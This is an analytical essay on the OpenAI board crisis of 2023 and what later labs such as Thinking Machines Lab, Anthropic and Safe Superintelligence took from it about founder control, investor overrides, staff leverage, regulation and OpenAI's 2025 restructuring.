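The finding on safety contradicts an early suggestion in The Economist that the directors thought OpenAI was pursuing new products with too little care. It conflicts less with the testimony than it first appears to, because if a chief executive says that a committee approved three features when it approved one, the directors have lost a reliable source of information even if all three features are harmless. Schizer made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, and he said that a board could not accept this even if the model proved safe.

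OpenAI did not publish the full report, which Zilis testified was her biggest concern about the affair. The directors who commissioned it also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor said the review had concluded that the old board's members acted in good faith, and a whitewash would probably have been harder on them.

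### Why a lawful decision did not last

After Altman and Brockman were off the board, three of its four remaining members were independent directors, so they still had a majority when Sutskever changed his mind. They could have kept Shear as chief executive and refused to resign. Some investors considered suing, according to Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, but the nonprofit's control of the company made that difficult, and the directors gave way to other pressure.

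About 97% of employees, roughly 750 people, signed the staff letter threatening to resign. Signing was easier than resigning, and some people probably signed because everyone around them had, so nobody knows how many would have left. But losing even a few dozen researchers would have put OpenAI in serious trouble, because they would have been very hard to replace. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. He testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his decision "a Hail Mary".

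Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. This gave employees a good reason to want Altman back, but it also made their threat to leave less convincing, because the shares would be worth little if everyone left. There is little evidence about their motives. Sutskever said he had not worried about his own equity that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. His answer is weak evidence about other employees because he was a founder who had voted for the dismissal.

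Microsoft's offer solved the employees' main problem by giving them somewhere to go. Nadella told the court that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft already had a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much of the same work.

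The offer also weakened the directors' best argument for holding out. Toner's remark about destroying the company makes sense if closing OpenAI would stop dangerous work. But if nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the work would continue inside a listed company whose directors had no duty to the charity's mission. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer to have Altman at OpenAI, where the charity could still supervise him to some extent.

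OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers made all this worse, though it is harder to show that this dependence changed anyone's mind. Microsoft had built supercomputers for OpenAI, and much of its $10 billion investment in 2023 was to come as computing time. Neither Piedmont Exedra nor Courthouse News reported any testimony that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off. Microsoft hardly needed to make that threat, because any new researchers the directors eventually hired would still have worked on its machines.

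The directors also failed to explain themselves. Nadella said he could not get clear answers from them and suspected "jealousies". Murati complained that nobody could trust the process, although she had texted Altman that the directors "walked me through all the reasons". The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect her and Sutskever as sources. McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup". Staff had to choose between that story and the board's statement, which gave no examples.

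Toner put much of the blame on Murati, who could have told employees that her own concerns had helped persuade the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". This criticism is partly fair, but the directors made a mistake by choosing Murati as interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision.

Of these pressures, the threat of mass departure, backed by Microsoft's offer, has the strongest evidence for being decisive. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, Murati told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. By Tuesday the directors had given way, after Microsoft made its offer public, nearly the whole staff signed the letter and Sutskever changed sides. Sutskever, Murati and Nadella all described in testimony a fear that the company would fall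 apart. The board's silence probably explains why so many people signed so quickly. The share sale may have influenced them too, but nobody has shown that they would have acted differently without it.

### The terms of Altman's return

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to Legal60's *Lessons From OpenAI*. The new board also promised an independent review of the dismissal, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted.

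Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman remained. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the review. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined at the same time. The board also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and a committee on OpenAI's mission, and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest.

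Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded its Superalignment Team, which had worked on keeping extremely powerful AI under control.

Microsoft's influence over the new board went beyond having an observer on it. Jurors saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible directors, and Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about having made his return conditional on the old board's removal and Nadella's approval of a new one. Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a coup, which Nadella denied. Nadella's surprise at the dismissal that Friday makes an earlier plot unlikely. But Microsoft was consulted on who OpenAI's directors should be, even though it had no vote on them.

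### Did nonprofit control fail?

Altman has said much the same as his critics about the board's power to fire him. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, he said that the board had the legal ability to do so but that in practice it "didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. OpenAI's lawyer then had him clarify that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

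Nonprofit control did work as its designers had promised in 2019. Four directors removed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups overnight, without needing investors' consent. The charity's board still had the final say over the company after Altman returned. The law blog post *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* argues that the directors were acting responsibly if they could no longer tell whether Altman was advancing the charity's purposes. WilmerHale's finding that they acted within their discretion supports this.

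The power to dismiss a CEO is of limited use to directors who cannot make the dismissal last. Unilever took about a year to undo a decision by Ben & Jerry's independent directors, while OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Altman in five days. Zilis, who had helped oversee the Microsoft partnership as a director, changed her view of it after hearing Nadella say that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Nadella testified that he was talking about technology. The episode partly supports him, since he could not stop the dismissal and could only make it ruinous to maintain.

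The other view is that the design was sound and the directors used it badly. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. Better-prepared directors would have interviewed the people named in his memo and put the accusations to Altman. They would have found a successor willing to defend the decision, called Nadella before the announcement, and given employees at least one example of what Altman had done. These steps would very likely have made some difference to the staff, who, in Sutskever's view, had no strong feelings beforehand.

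But most of those steps required time or trust that the directors did not have. Interviews would have alerted Altman, and so might a call to Nadella, who later took his side. Altman needed to win over only one of the four directors to stop them. Sutskever was an obvious candidate because he had recently supported removing Toner and would soon support bringing Altman back. The critics also could not strengthen their position by filling the vacant seats, because that too required four votes.

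Bad execution therefore explains the size of the revolt better than its success. Even if the directors had made their case well and kept half the staff, about 385 people could still have followed Altman to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers OpenAI depended on.

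## What did later AI labs learn from the OpenAI board crisis?

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, people disagreed about which part of the company had failed. Some concluded that the directors had too much power over a founder. Others thought the directors had too little information, or too little protection from investors and staff. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman decided that AI companies needed outside regulation.

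### Founder control at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for one weekend of the crisis, left the company in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. By spring 2025 she was close to raising $2 billion from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Information reported, based on documents that potential investors had received, that the terms gave Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

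Murati has one more vote than all the other directors combined, so she always has a majority. On a five-member board, she has five votes and the others have four. If investors later obtain three more seats, she has eight votes and the others have seven. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, calls this essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting a takeover offer or firing executives. Her power goes beyond a veto, because she could also pass a proposal that every other director opposed.

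Altman could have used such a vote to stop his own dismissal. OpenAI's board had five other directors, so he would have had six votes, one more than the rest combined. The four directors who wanted him out would have lost 7 to 4 if Greg Brockman had voted with Altman, and 6 to 5 if Brockman had voted with them.

A weighted board vote does not stop stockholders from replacing directors. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of standard ones, which would help the team block such a change. If a company had 100 shares and its founders owned only one, that share would have 100 votes against 99 for everyone else.

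Thinking Machines declined to comment on the terms, so their connection with the crisis is an inference, though a plausible one. Murati saw OpenAI's board dismiss one chief executive on a Friday and replace her on the Sunday. But Greg Sands, a venture capitalist, gave Garfinkle a more ordinary explanation. Each funding round tends to add an investor to a start-up's board until investors control it, and a weighted vote prevents this. Elon Musk already valued control before the crisis, since he had demanded it at OpenAI in 2017. SpaceX has since told investors that nobody can dismiss Musk as its chief executive without his consent, according to a Reuters report quoted in Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*.

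Investors disagreed about whether Murati's terms were wise. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought backers could expect to at least get their money back, because a company like Microsoft would pay a billion dollars or two just to hire the team. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board", since other directors would have no real say in major decisions. Butler's argument is reasonable for an investor, but it offers no reassurance to people outside the company who might want someone to be able to overrule its founder.

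### Why control did not keep the co-founders

Thinking Machines completed its $2 billion round in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta late that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. By then, three of the six co-founders listed on *Thinking Machines*, a page about the company by its investor Lightspeed, had left.

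The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report that Murati told staff her company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who by then ran OpenAI's applications business, told her staff that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him.

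Murati's voting power was of little use here. A chief executive can ordinarily dismiss an executive without it, and board votes cannot make a researcher stay. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, although unclear product plans had also frustrated some staff. Established companies could offer more cash, shares that employees could sell sooner, and more computing power. According to The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026), Murati played down the departures in June, saying that a new lab goes through the usual volatility of a start-up in less time.

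Thinking Machines Lab has recovered somewhat. In March 2026 the chip maker Nvidia made what the lab called a significant investment in it, and the lab agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems as part of a partnership (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). In July the lab released a large model, described in *Inkling* (2026), that anyone can download and modify.

Raising money was harder. Forkast (2026) reported that an earlier attempt at a valuation of $50 billion to $60 billion had failed. By September the lab was discussing a new round at $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. The round might bring in $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November, when the lab announced another Inkling model, it was reportedly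 seeking a valuation of about 260 billion yuan, close to the September figure (孙, 2026, *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*).

Murati was still chief executive after these events, but there is no sign that investors tried to remove her, so her vote is untested. Her vote may also be temporary. Garfinkle notes that investors in later rounds can ask for more traditional terms if a company performs poorly. Nvidia might gain influence without asking for a board seat, because it would supply both the lab's chips and much of its new money.

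### Should investors be able to overrule the guardians?

Anthropic already had an investor override before the OpenAI board crisis, so the crisis did not prompt it to add one. But its investors and clients still wanted reassurance, which Brian Israel, then its general counsel, gave them.

Israel also had to reassure people who worried that investors would rush the company. He told TIME that there was a "very clear economic advantage" in having the best model on the market for longer, while more time for testing made a launch safer. Anthropic's founders did not want to be "railroaded" into releasing a model they were unsure about. Israel was therefore promising investors that the trustees guarding Anthropic's mission could not wreck the company, while also promising everyone else that investors could not rush it. Both promises can be true only if the trustees have enough power to delay a launch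 but not enough to cause a crisis.

In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the law professor Jesse Fried defends the override, arguing that it restrains guardians "because they don't want to be thrown out". He expects them to back off when investors strongly object. He also points out that neither Murati nor Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, gave their new companies mission guardians.

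The crisis supports this lesson only in part. OpenAI's investors had no legal way to overrule the directors, yet they got the chief executive they wanted within five days. An override might have produced the same result with less damage, since investors could have replaced the directors without nearly all the staff having to threaten to quit. But it might have been too slow, because investors holding most of the votes would have had to agree on a plan over a weekend, while Microsoft was already preparing to hire all of OpenAI's staff.

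Anthropic's investor override would not have given Microsoft a vote either, if Microsoft had held non-voting shares as Amazon and Google did at Anthropic in 2024. Microsoft's influence came from its job offer to Altman and the computers it supplied to OpenAI, and an override would have left both in place. But if the directors had known that investors could dismiss them, they might never have acted against Altman. Whether that would have been better depends on whether they were right about him, which no court or published investigation has settled.

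### Employees can veto a decision by leaving

During the crisis, OpenAI's staff united behind the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which Murati repeated. Fortune (2024) wrote that the slogan was ageing badly by the time she left, because so many of those people had gone. The crisis still strongly supports the underlying lesson that a lab depends on its staff, since the threat of mass departure probably made the board give way.

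People who leave separately have much less influence than people who leave together. Sutskever's departure in May 2024 did not save OpenAI's Superalignment Team, and Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind over its military agreement did not stop the agreement. At Thinking Machines, departures hurt the company but did not force Murati out.

Employees could in principle use the same power to stop a dangerous release. The events of 2023 are poor evidence that they would, because the staff were defending a popular leader whose return also protected the value of their shares. If they objected to a profitable product, they would be risking their own money.

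Labs have tried to keep staff mainly by paying them better, often in shares, which makes it even harder for a board to delay a product for safety. If every researcher at a lab has shares worth $5 million and a delay cuts the share price by 20%, each loses $1 million on paper. Many would accept that for a good reason, but the board would have to persuade several hundred people, any of whom a competitor may be trying to hire. Anthropic's trustees may face this problem too, since its employees also own shares.

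### What directors need before they act

Murati stands by the criticism of Altman that she gave the directors, but thinks the directors prepared badly. In *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, she said that there "wasn't any transition plan" and that the directors had given little thought to transparency or bringing the staff along. She wished she had paused to understand the plan before acting. She also said that OpenAI would quite likely have imploded if she had not stepped in.

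Her complaint about transparency is fair, though Toner made much the same complaint about her. Before the dismissal, the directors could have agreed with their sources on what everyone would say in public. If the sources had refused to let them give even one example, the directors would at least have known how weak their public case would be.

Boards also needed a way to check what management told them. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Altman denies trying to deceive the board. A director who heard a similar statement could ask the legal team, but a company's lawyers may be reluctant to contradict a chief executive they work with every day. A lawyer hired by the board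 would have less reason to hold back.

A small permanent staff working for the board would also make it easier to investigate a chief executive discreetly. If the staff asked questions every month, one more interview would do little to reveal an investigation. OpenAI's anonymous hotline serves a similar purpose, but it depends on someone deciding to use it.

Directors can have better information and still use it badly. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, argued within weeks of the crisis that directors needed more than independence from executives and investors. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thought they also needed some incentive to pursue the social goal, and perhaps outside scrutiny of their decisions. This is a good criticism of OpenAI's old board, whose members chose one another and told the public almost nothing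 about their work. But scrutiny might also have made them more cautious about dismissing Altman, since they would have had to defend their evidence to outsiders.

The crisis is clearer evidence for giving a board its own staff and lawyers than for founder control, but neither would have prevented Microsoft's job offer.

### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman and then left the board, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself. Their experience had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they wanted governments to create effective regulation immediately. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they also cited later events, including Altman's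 return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff.

Toner and McCauley's argument relies on a single badly managed dismissal, which cannot show that every company's internal checks will fail. They had also tried and failed to govern OpenAI themselves, and blaming the system is more comfortable than blaming their own preparation. WilmerHale's review found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the crisis was not a simple contest between safety and profit.

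But they claimed only that self-governance was unreliable, and the crisis supports that claim. OpenAI had given its directors about as much legal independence from investors as a company can, and they still could not make a lawful decision last. The pressure on them came partly from profit, through Microsoft's investment and perhaps the employees' planned share sale.

Regulation would have an advantage over any board because it could apply to every company. OpenAI's staff could take their work to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. If the law had required safety testing before the release of a powerful model, Microsoft would have had to do it too, so staff could not have avoided the testing by moving there. Such a law would also give careful companies less reason to fear losing customers to careless ones. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) likewise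 argues that AI's possible effects on society are so large that government must play a crucial role, whatever structures the labs adopt.

Regulation could not have replaced the board altogether, because the directors would still have had to judge whether Altman was honest with them and whether he was the right person to run OpenAI. Companies can also put pressure on lawmakers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because of industry claims in favour of self-regulation. Toner and McCauley had anticipated such pressure and wanted policymakers to act independently of AI companies.

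A different response to the veto, published on the legal website Lawfare, argued that anyone who still favoured self-regulation should learn from OpenAI's failure and do more to protect mission guardians from the profit motive and from the company's own hierarchy. Fried drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events, that guardians need to fear investors a little.

### Where the lessons conflict

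Founder control removes a board's power to dismiss the chief executive, which OpenAI's board tried to use. Under her reported terms at Thinking Machines, Murati could vote down a proposal to dismiss her, even if the board had investigated thoroughly and published strong reasons. The directors could still resign in protest or warn investors, which might matter a good deal to a company trying to raise money.

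Murati seems to see the danger in general. When an interviewer asked her whether people should trust Altman, she answered that governance "should not hinge on one person", because even well-intentioned people misjudge the consequences of their decisions. She did not exempt herself, but her reported extra votes make her own company's governance depend on her to an unusual degree. A founder might reasonably want secure control while a lab is small and other companies are trying to buy it or hire its staff. That argument gets weaker as the lab's models become more powerful, and the reported terms set no date or capability level at which her extra votes would end.

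She offered openness as part of the answer, saying that more people can take part in decisions about AI if labs share their knowledge and tools. Releasing Inkling lets outsiders examine and adapt the model without her permission. But they can examine it only after she decides to release it, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Outside researchers who found a serious danger could warn the public but could not make Thinking Machines change its plans for the next model.

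Founder control does not conflict with regulation in the same way, since a regulator's authority does not depend on votes inside the company. But it does leave the regulator with more to do, because if a founder can outvote every director, the law may be the only thing that can stop a release the founder wants.

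## Does having no products protect a lab from commercial pressure?

Ilya Sutskever voted to fire Altman, reversed himself within days and left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy, as Fortune (2024) reported. SSI has no known mission guardian. It relies on its business plan for restraint, which is to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence.

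The founders promised "one goal and one product" in Safe Superintelligence's *Superintelligence is within reach*, their founding statement. They wrote that this focus would spare them "management overhead or product cycles", and that their business model insulated safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". They also planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not explain how anyone would tell which was ahead. By safety, Sutskever meant something like nuclear safety, as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

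### The case for selling nothing

A lab that sells a model has customers who expect a better one soon, rivals who may release theirs first, and launch dates to meet. An extra two months of safety testing costs it sales, so managers will sometimes cut the testing short or convince themselves that the model doesn't need it. For a lab with nothing to sell, the same delay costs only two months of wages and computing.

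OpenAI's history supports the claim that products distort decisions. Murati complained about the company's revenue goal, and the safety approvals for GPT-4 were disputed. Sutskever, who saw much of this from the inside, told Patel in November 2025 that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs.

Sutskever also argued that a lab without products gets more research for its money. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, much less than its rivals, but those rivals spend a large part of their computing budgets on running models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and their researchers must work on product features. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. At that rate, SSI's $3 billion would last six or seven months.

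Sutskever replied that bigger labs spread their computing power over more projects, and that new ideas often need little of it. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program he helped create, ran on two graphics processors. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He accepted that building the best system takes much more computing power.

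It is harder to show that a lab escapes commercial pressure by selling nothing, because customers are only one source of it.

### Investors still want their money back

SSI had raised about $8 billion by October 2026, according to the timeline in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a set of forecasts about the company.

| Date | New money | Reported valuation |
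|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not public |

The last sum comes from press reports, since NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" without giving a figure. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites PitchBook data that put the total at more than $7 billion.

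SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although Fortune (2025) noted midway through that the company had no product ready for market. Investors who paid the higher price need SSI to become extremely valuable, and they may have to wait a long time. Sutskever told Patel that a system that could learn as well as a person, and become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. An investor who bought at a $32 billion valuation and wants a 20% annual return needs SSI to be worth about $80 billion after five years or $1.2 trillion after twenty, even ignoring dilution.

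Gross had suggested a much shorter wait, telling Reuters in September 2024 that SSI wanted investors who would support "a couple of years doing R&D" before it brought its product to market (Reuters, carried by Business Day, 2024). That period was nearly over when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The article gave no source, so the estimate is weak evidence.

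The same article reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model within days. No launch followed. Sutskever may have resisted his investors, or Baker may have been wrong about the company's plans.

Selling nothing can also make a lab more dependent on investors. Suppose a company called Alder has $4 billion in cash, spends $2 billion a year on research and has no products. It finishes its system, finds a dangerous fault and expects the repair to take three years, but its money will run out after two. If Alder also earned $1.5 billion a year from older models after paying the cost of serving customers, the same cash would last eight years.

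Alder's older models would let it take its time with the new one. SSI has no older models to rely on, and under its original plan its first product would also be its most dangerous. The founders can fairly claim to have removed many short-term pressures, but the company would still face a very large one when deciding whether its superintelligence is safe to release.

### Computers and staff

SSI also has to buy computing power. In July 2025 Sutskever told staff and investors that "we have the compute, we have the team", in a message reproduced in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025). Four months later he told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas. In July 2026 the company agreed to a partnership with Nvidia that would increase its computing power about tenfold, and Sutskever said it now had research "worthy of scaling up".

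These statements are consistent, since testing an idea takes far less computing than building the best possible system with it. But they suggest that SSI was relatively independent only while its experiments were small. Nvidia agreed to the partnership after getting what it called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI still had to persuade an outsider that it was making progress, although it could do so in private and without a finished product.

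Globes thought that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If so, Nvidia will be both a large shareholder and an essential supplier, much as Microsoft was to OpenAI. But unlike Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology, Nvidia has no publicly known licence to SSI's, so it may have less influence.

Competitors can hire SSI's people whether or not it sells anything. According to CTech, Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, when that failed, hired Gross and his investment partner, Nat Friedman. Their partnership, NFDG, had invested in SSI's first funding round. Gross left on 29 June, and Sutskever took over as chief executive, with Levy as president.

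Patel asked why a co-founder would leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Gross had gained "near-term liquidity", or money he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. That answer is reasonable, and SSI lost a smaller share of its co-founders (one of three) than Thinking Machines did (three of six). But SSI had only about 50 employees in 2026, so a rival could do serious damage by hiring a few of them, and SSI has no sales revenue to help it match the offers.

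### Fewer people to find faults

A lab that releases nothing hears from few outsiders about what is wrong with its models. Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason superintelligence would be different. Sutskever replied that SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually. He imagined it as something like a very bright 15-year-old who would know little at first and learn each job partly by trial and error.

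Gradual release answers only part of the objection. It limits how many people an early fault can hurt, but SSI would still be starting with a system that could learn almost anything, without having seen how the public used a weaker one. It could get some of the missing feedback by letting outside researchers test its models privately. SSI has not announced any such testing, and by October 2026 it had released no model, product or paper.

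Sutskever had moved towards Patel's view. He told Patel that he now put more weight on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", because even most people who work on AI cannot imagine a powerful system until they see one. He predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once their systems felt powerful.

Sutskever believes that SSI's technical approach sets it apart from other labs. If he is right, its system may fail in ways that nobody has learned about from other companies' models. That would strengthen the case for showing the system to the public early, even though other labs already show the public powerful AI.

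### How earlier labs gave up waiting

FutureSearch calls SSI to some degree the purest of the "neolabs", a group of billion-dollar start-ups founded by researchers who left the big labs. SSI has no products, while Thinking Machines Lab plans to offer some. When Thinking Machines and Nvidia announced their partnership, Nvidia described platforms that would deliver "customizable AI at scale". Both labs rely on Nvidia for money and chips, so having no products has not freed SSI from that need.

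DeepMind and OpenAI are better evidence of how long a lab can put research first, though neither promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Both needed more computing power than they could afford, so DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, and OpenAI took investment from Microsoft more than three years before it released ChatGPT.

Both labs accepted a powerful outside backer before they had a successful product. Their dependence on these backers began before commercial competition, which later made it worse. SSI's founders had seen what happened at OpenAI, and their plan deals more directly with the commercial pressure that followed ChatGPT than with the earlier need for computing power.

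SSI has raised far more private money than DeepMind had when Google bought it, so it may be able to wait longer than DeepMind did before seeking commercial backing. But SSI has not yet had to pay for the largest training runs without any sales, and OpenAI looked for a commercial partner when it reached that stage.

### What could stop SSI from changing its plan?

SSI has "a regular for-profit structure", according to the Reuters report in Business Day, which probably means it is not a PBC. The company has not disclosed who its directors are, how its shares vote or what rights its investors have, so outsiders do not know whether Sutskever has founder control, whether Nvidia can veto anything, or whether SSI has written its promise to sell nothing into any contract.

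Gross was still chief executive when Meta made its offer, yet Sutskever told Patel "I said no", as if the decision was his. He clearly had a great deal of influence. But a company's board must ordinarily approve its sale, and one refused offer does not show who controls the board.

Unless a private agreement prevents it, the directors of an ordinary company could drop the plan to have no products at their next meeting. Investors would have little reason to object to revenue. Some employees who joined to get away from product work might leave, but a successful product would make their shares more valuable.

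If SSI abandoned its plan, members of the public would have nobody to complain to. When OpenAI announced plans in late 2024 to overhaul its capped-profit structure, critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, as Weiss recounts. They could do this because a charity controlled OpenAI. No charity is known to control SSI, so the best protection for its plan is probably Sutskever's own wish to keep it.

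SSI's plan to go straight to superintelligence has become less firm. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He said he might change it if superintelligence took a long time to build, or because the world would benefit from having the most powerful AI in use. Asked how SSI would make money, he said the answer would "reveal itself".

SSI has not formally abandoned the plan, and it repeated the phrase "one goal and one product" in its July 2026 announcement with Nvidia. In October, FutureSearch forecast an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, down from 38% in August, and a 42% chance that SSI would show the public nothing through 2028.

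If SSI starts selling weaker models, outsiders will struggle to tell why. It might be running short of money, or Sutskever might believe that an early release is safer, and the reasons he has already given would fit either case. A binding rule against products would be a poor solution because it would also prevent early releases that might do some good. SSI could instead require people with no stake in the company to approve each release, much as OpenAI's founders planned in 2015 to require their board's consent for dangerous technology. It could then sell a model when there was a good reason to, without leaving the decision entirely to people who needed the money.

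## How much nonprofit control did OpenAI keep after its 2025 restructuring?

OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to choose the whole board of the business after the 2025 restructuring, but it gave up its claim to profits above investors' caps. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control as well. It dropped this plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then got it to put the nonprofit's remaining powers in writing.

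### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. On 27 December 2024 it announced that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, because major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI (OpenAI, 2024). Investors wanted to back OpenAI, but for sums this large they needed "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares without special limits. In May 2025 Altman told employees that making AI available to everyone might eventually require trillions of dollars.

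The old terms were unattractive to anyone investing on that scale. Returns were capped, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that investors would get none of the financial benefits of AGI because of how OpenAI would license it. OpenAI also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. This was odd, because OpenAI had deliberately chosen that arrangement in 2019.

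OpenAI did not name any particular investment that depended on the change, but its spending plans make the general argument believable. As part of the final deal, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). A company with spending commitments that large cannot rely on investors who see their money as closer to a donation.

### Three versions of the plan

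Under the December 2024 plan, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would swap its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, hire its own staff and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The plan would have made the nonprofit very rich but ended its supervision of AI development.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began looking into the plan on 9 October, more than two months before OpenAI announced it. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the transaction, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

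On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited civic leaders and talks with the two attorneys general. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still opposed the petition and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus, although OpenAI had already conceded the point about control.

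| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The PBC itself | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation |
| The nonprofit's work | Charitable projects | Control and charitable projects | Control, safety oversight and charitable projects |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Shares, amount undecided | Shares, amount undecided | 26% of the company and a warrant for more |
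| Investors' shares | Ordinary stock | Ordinary stock | Ordinary stock |

Every version of the plan therefore gave investors the ordinary shares they wanted. The attorneys general changed who would control the company, but the plan still removed the profit cap.

The sequence of events supports Fried and Reiter's view that OpenAI's charitable origins protected its guardians. OpenAI's investors and managers had reasons to prefer the December plan, and public officials were the main people with both a reason and the legal standing to resist it.

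### What the attorneys general obtained

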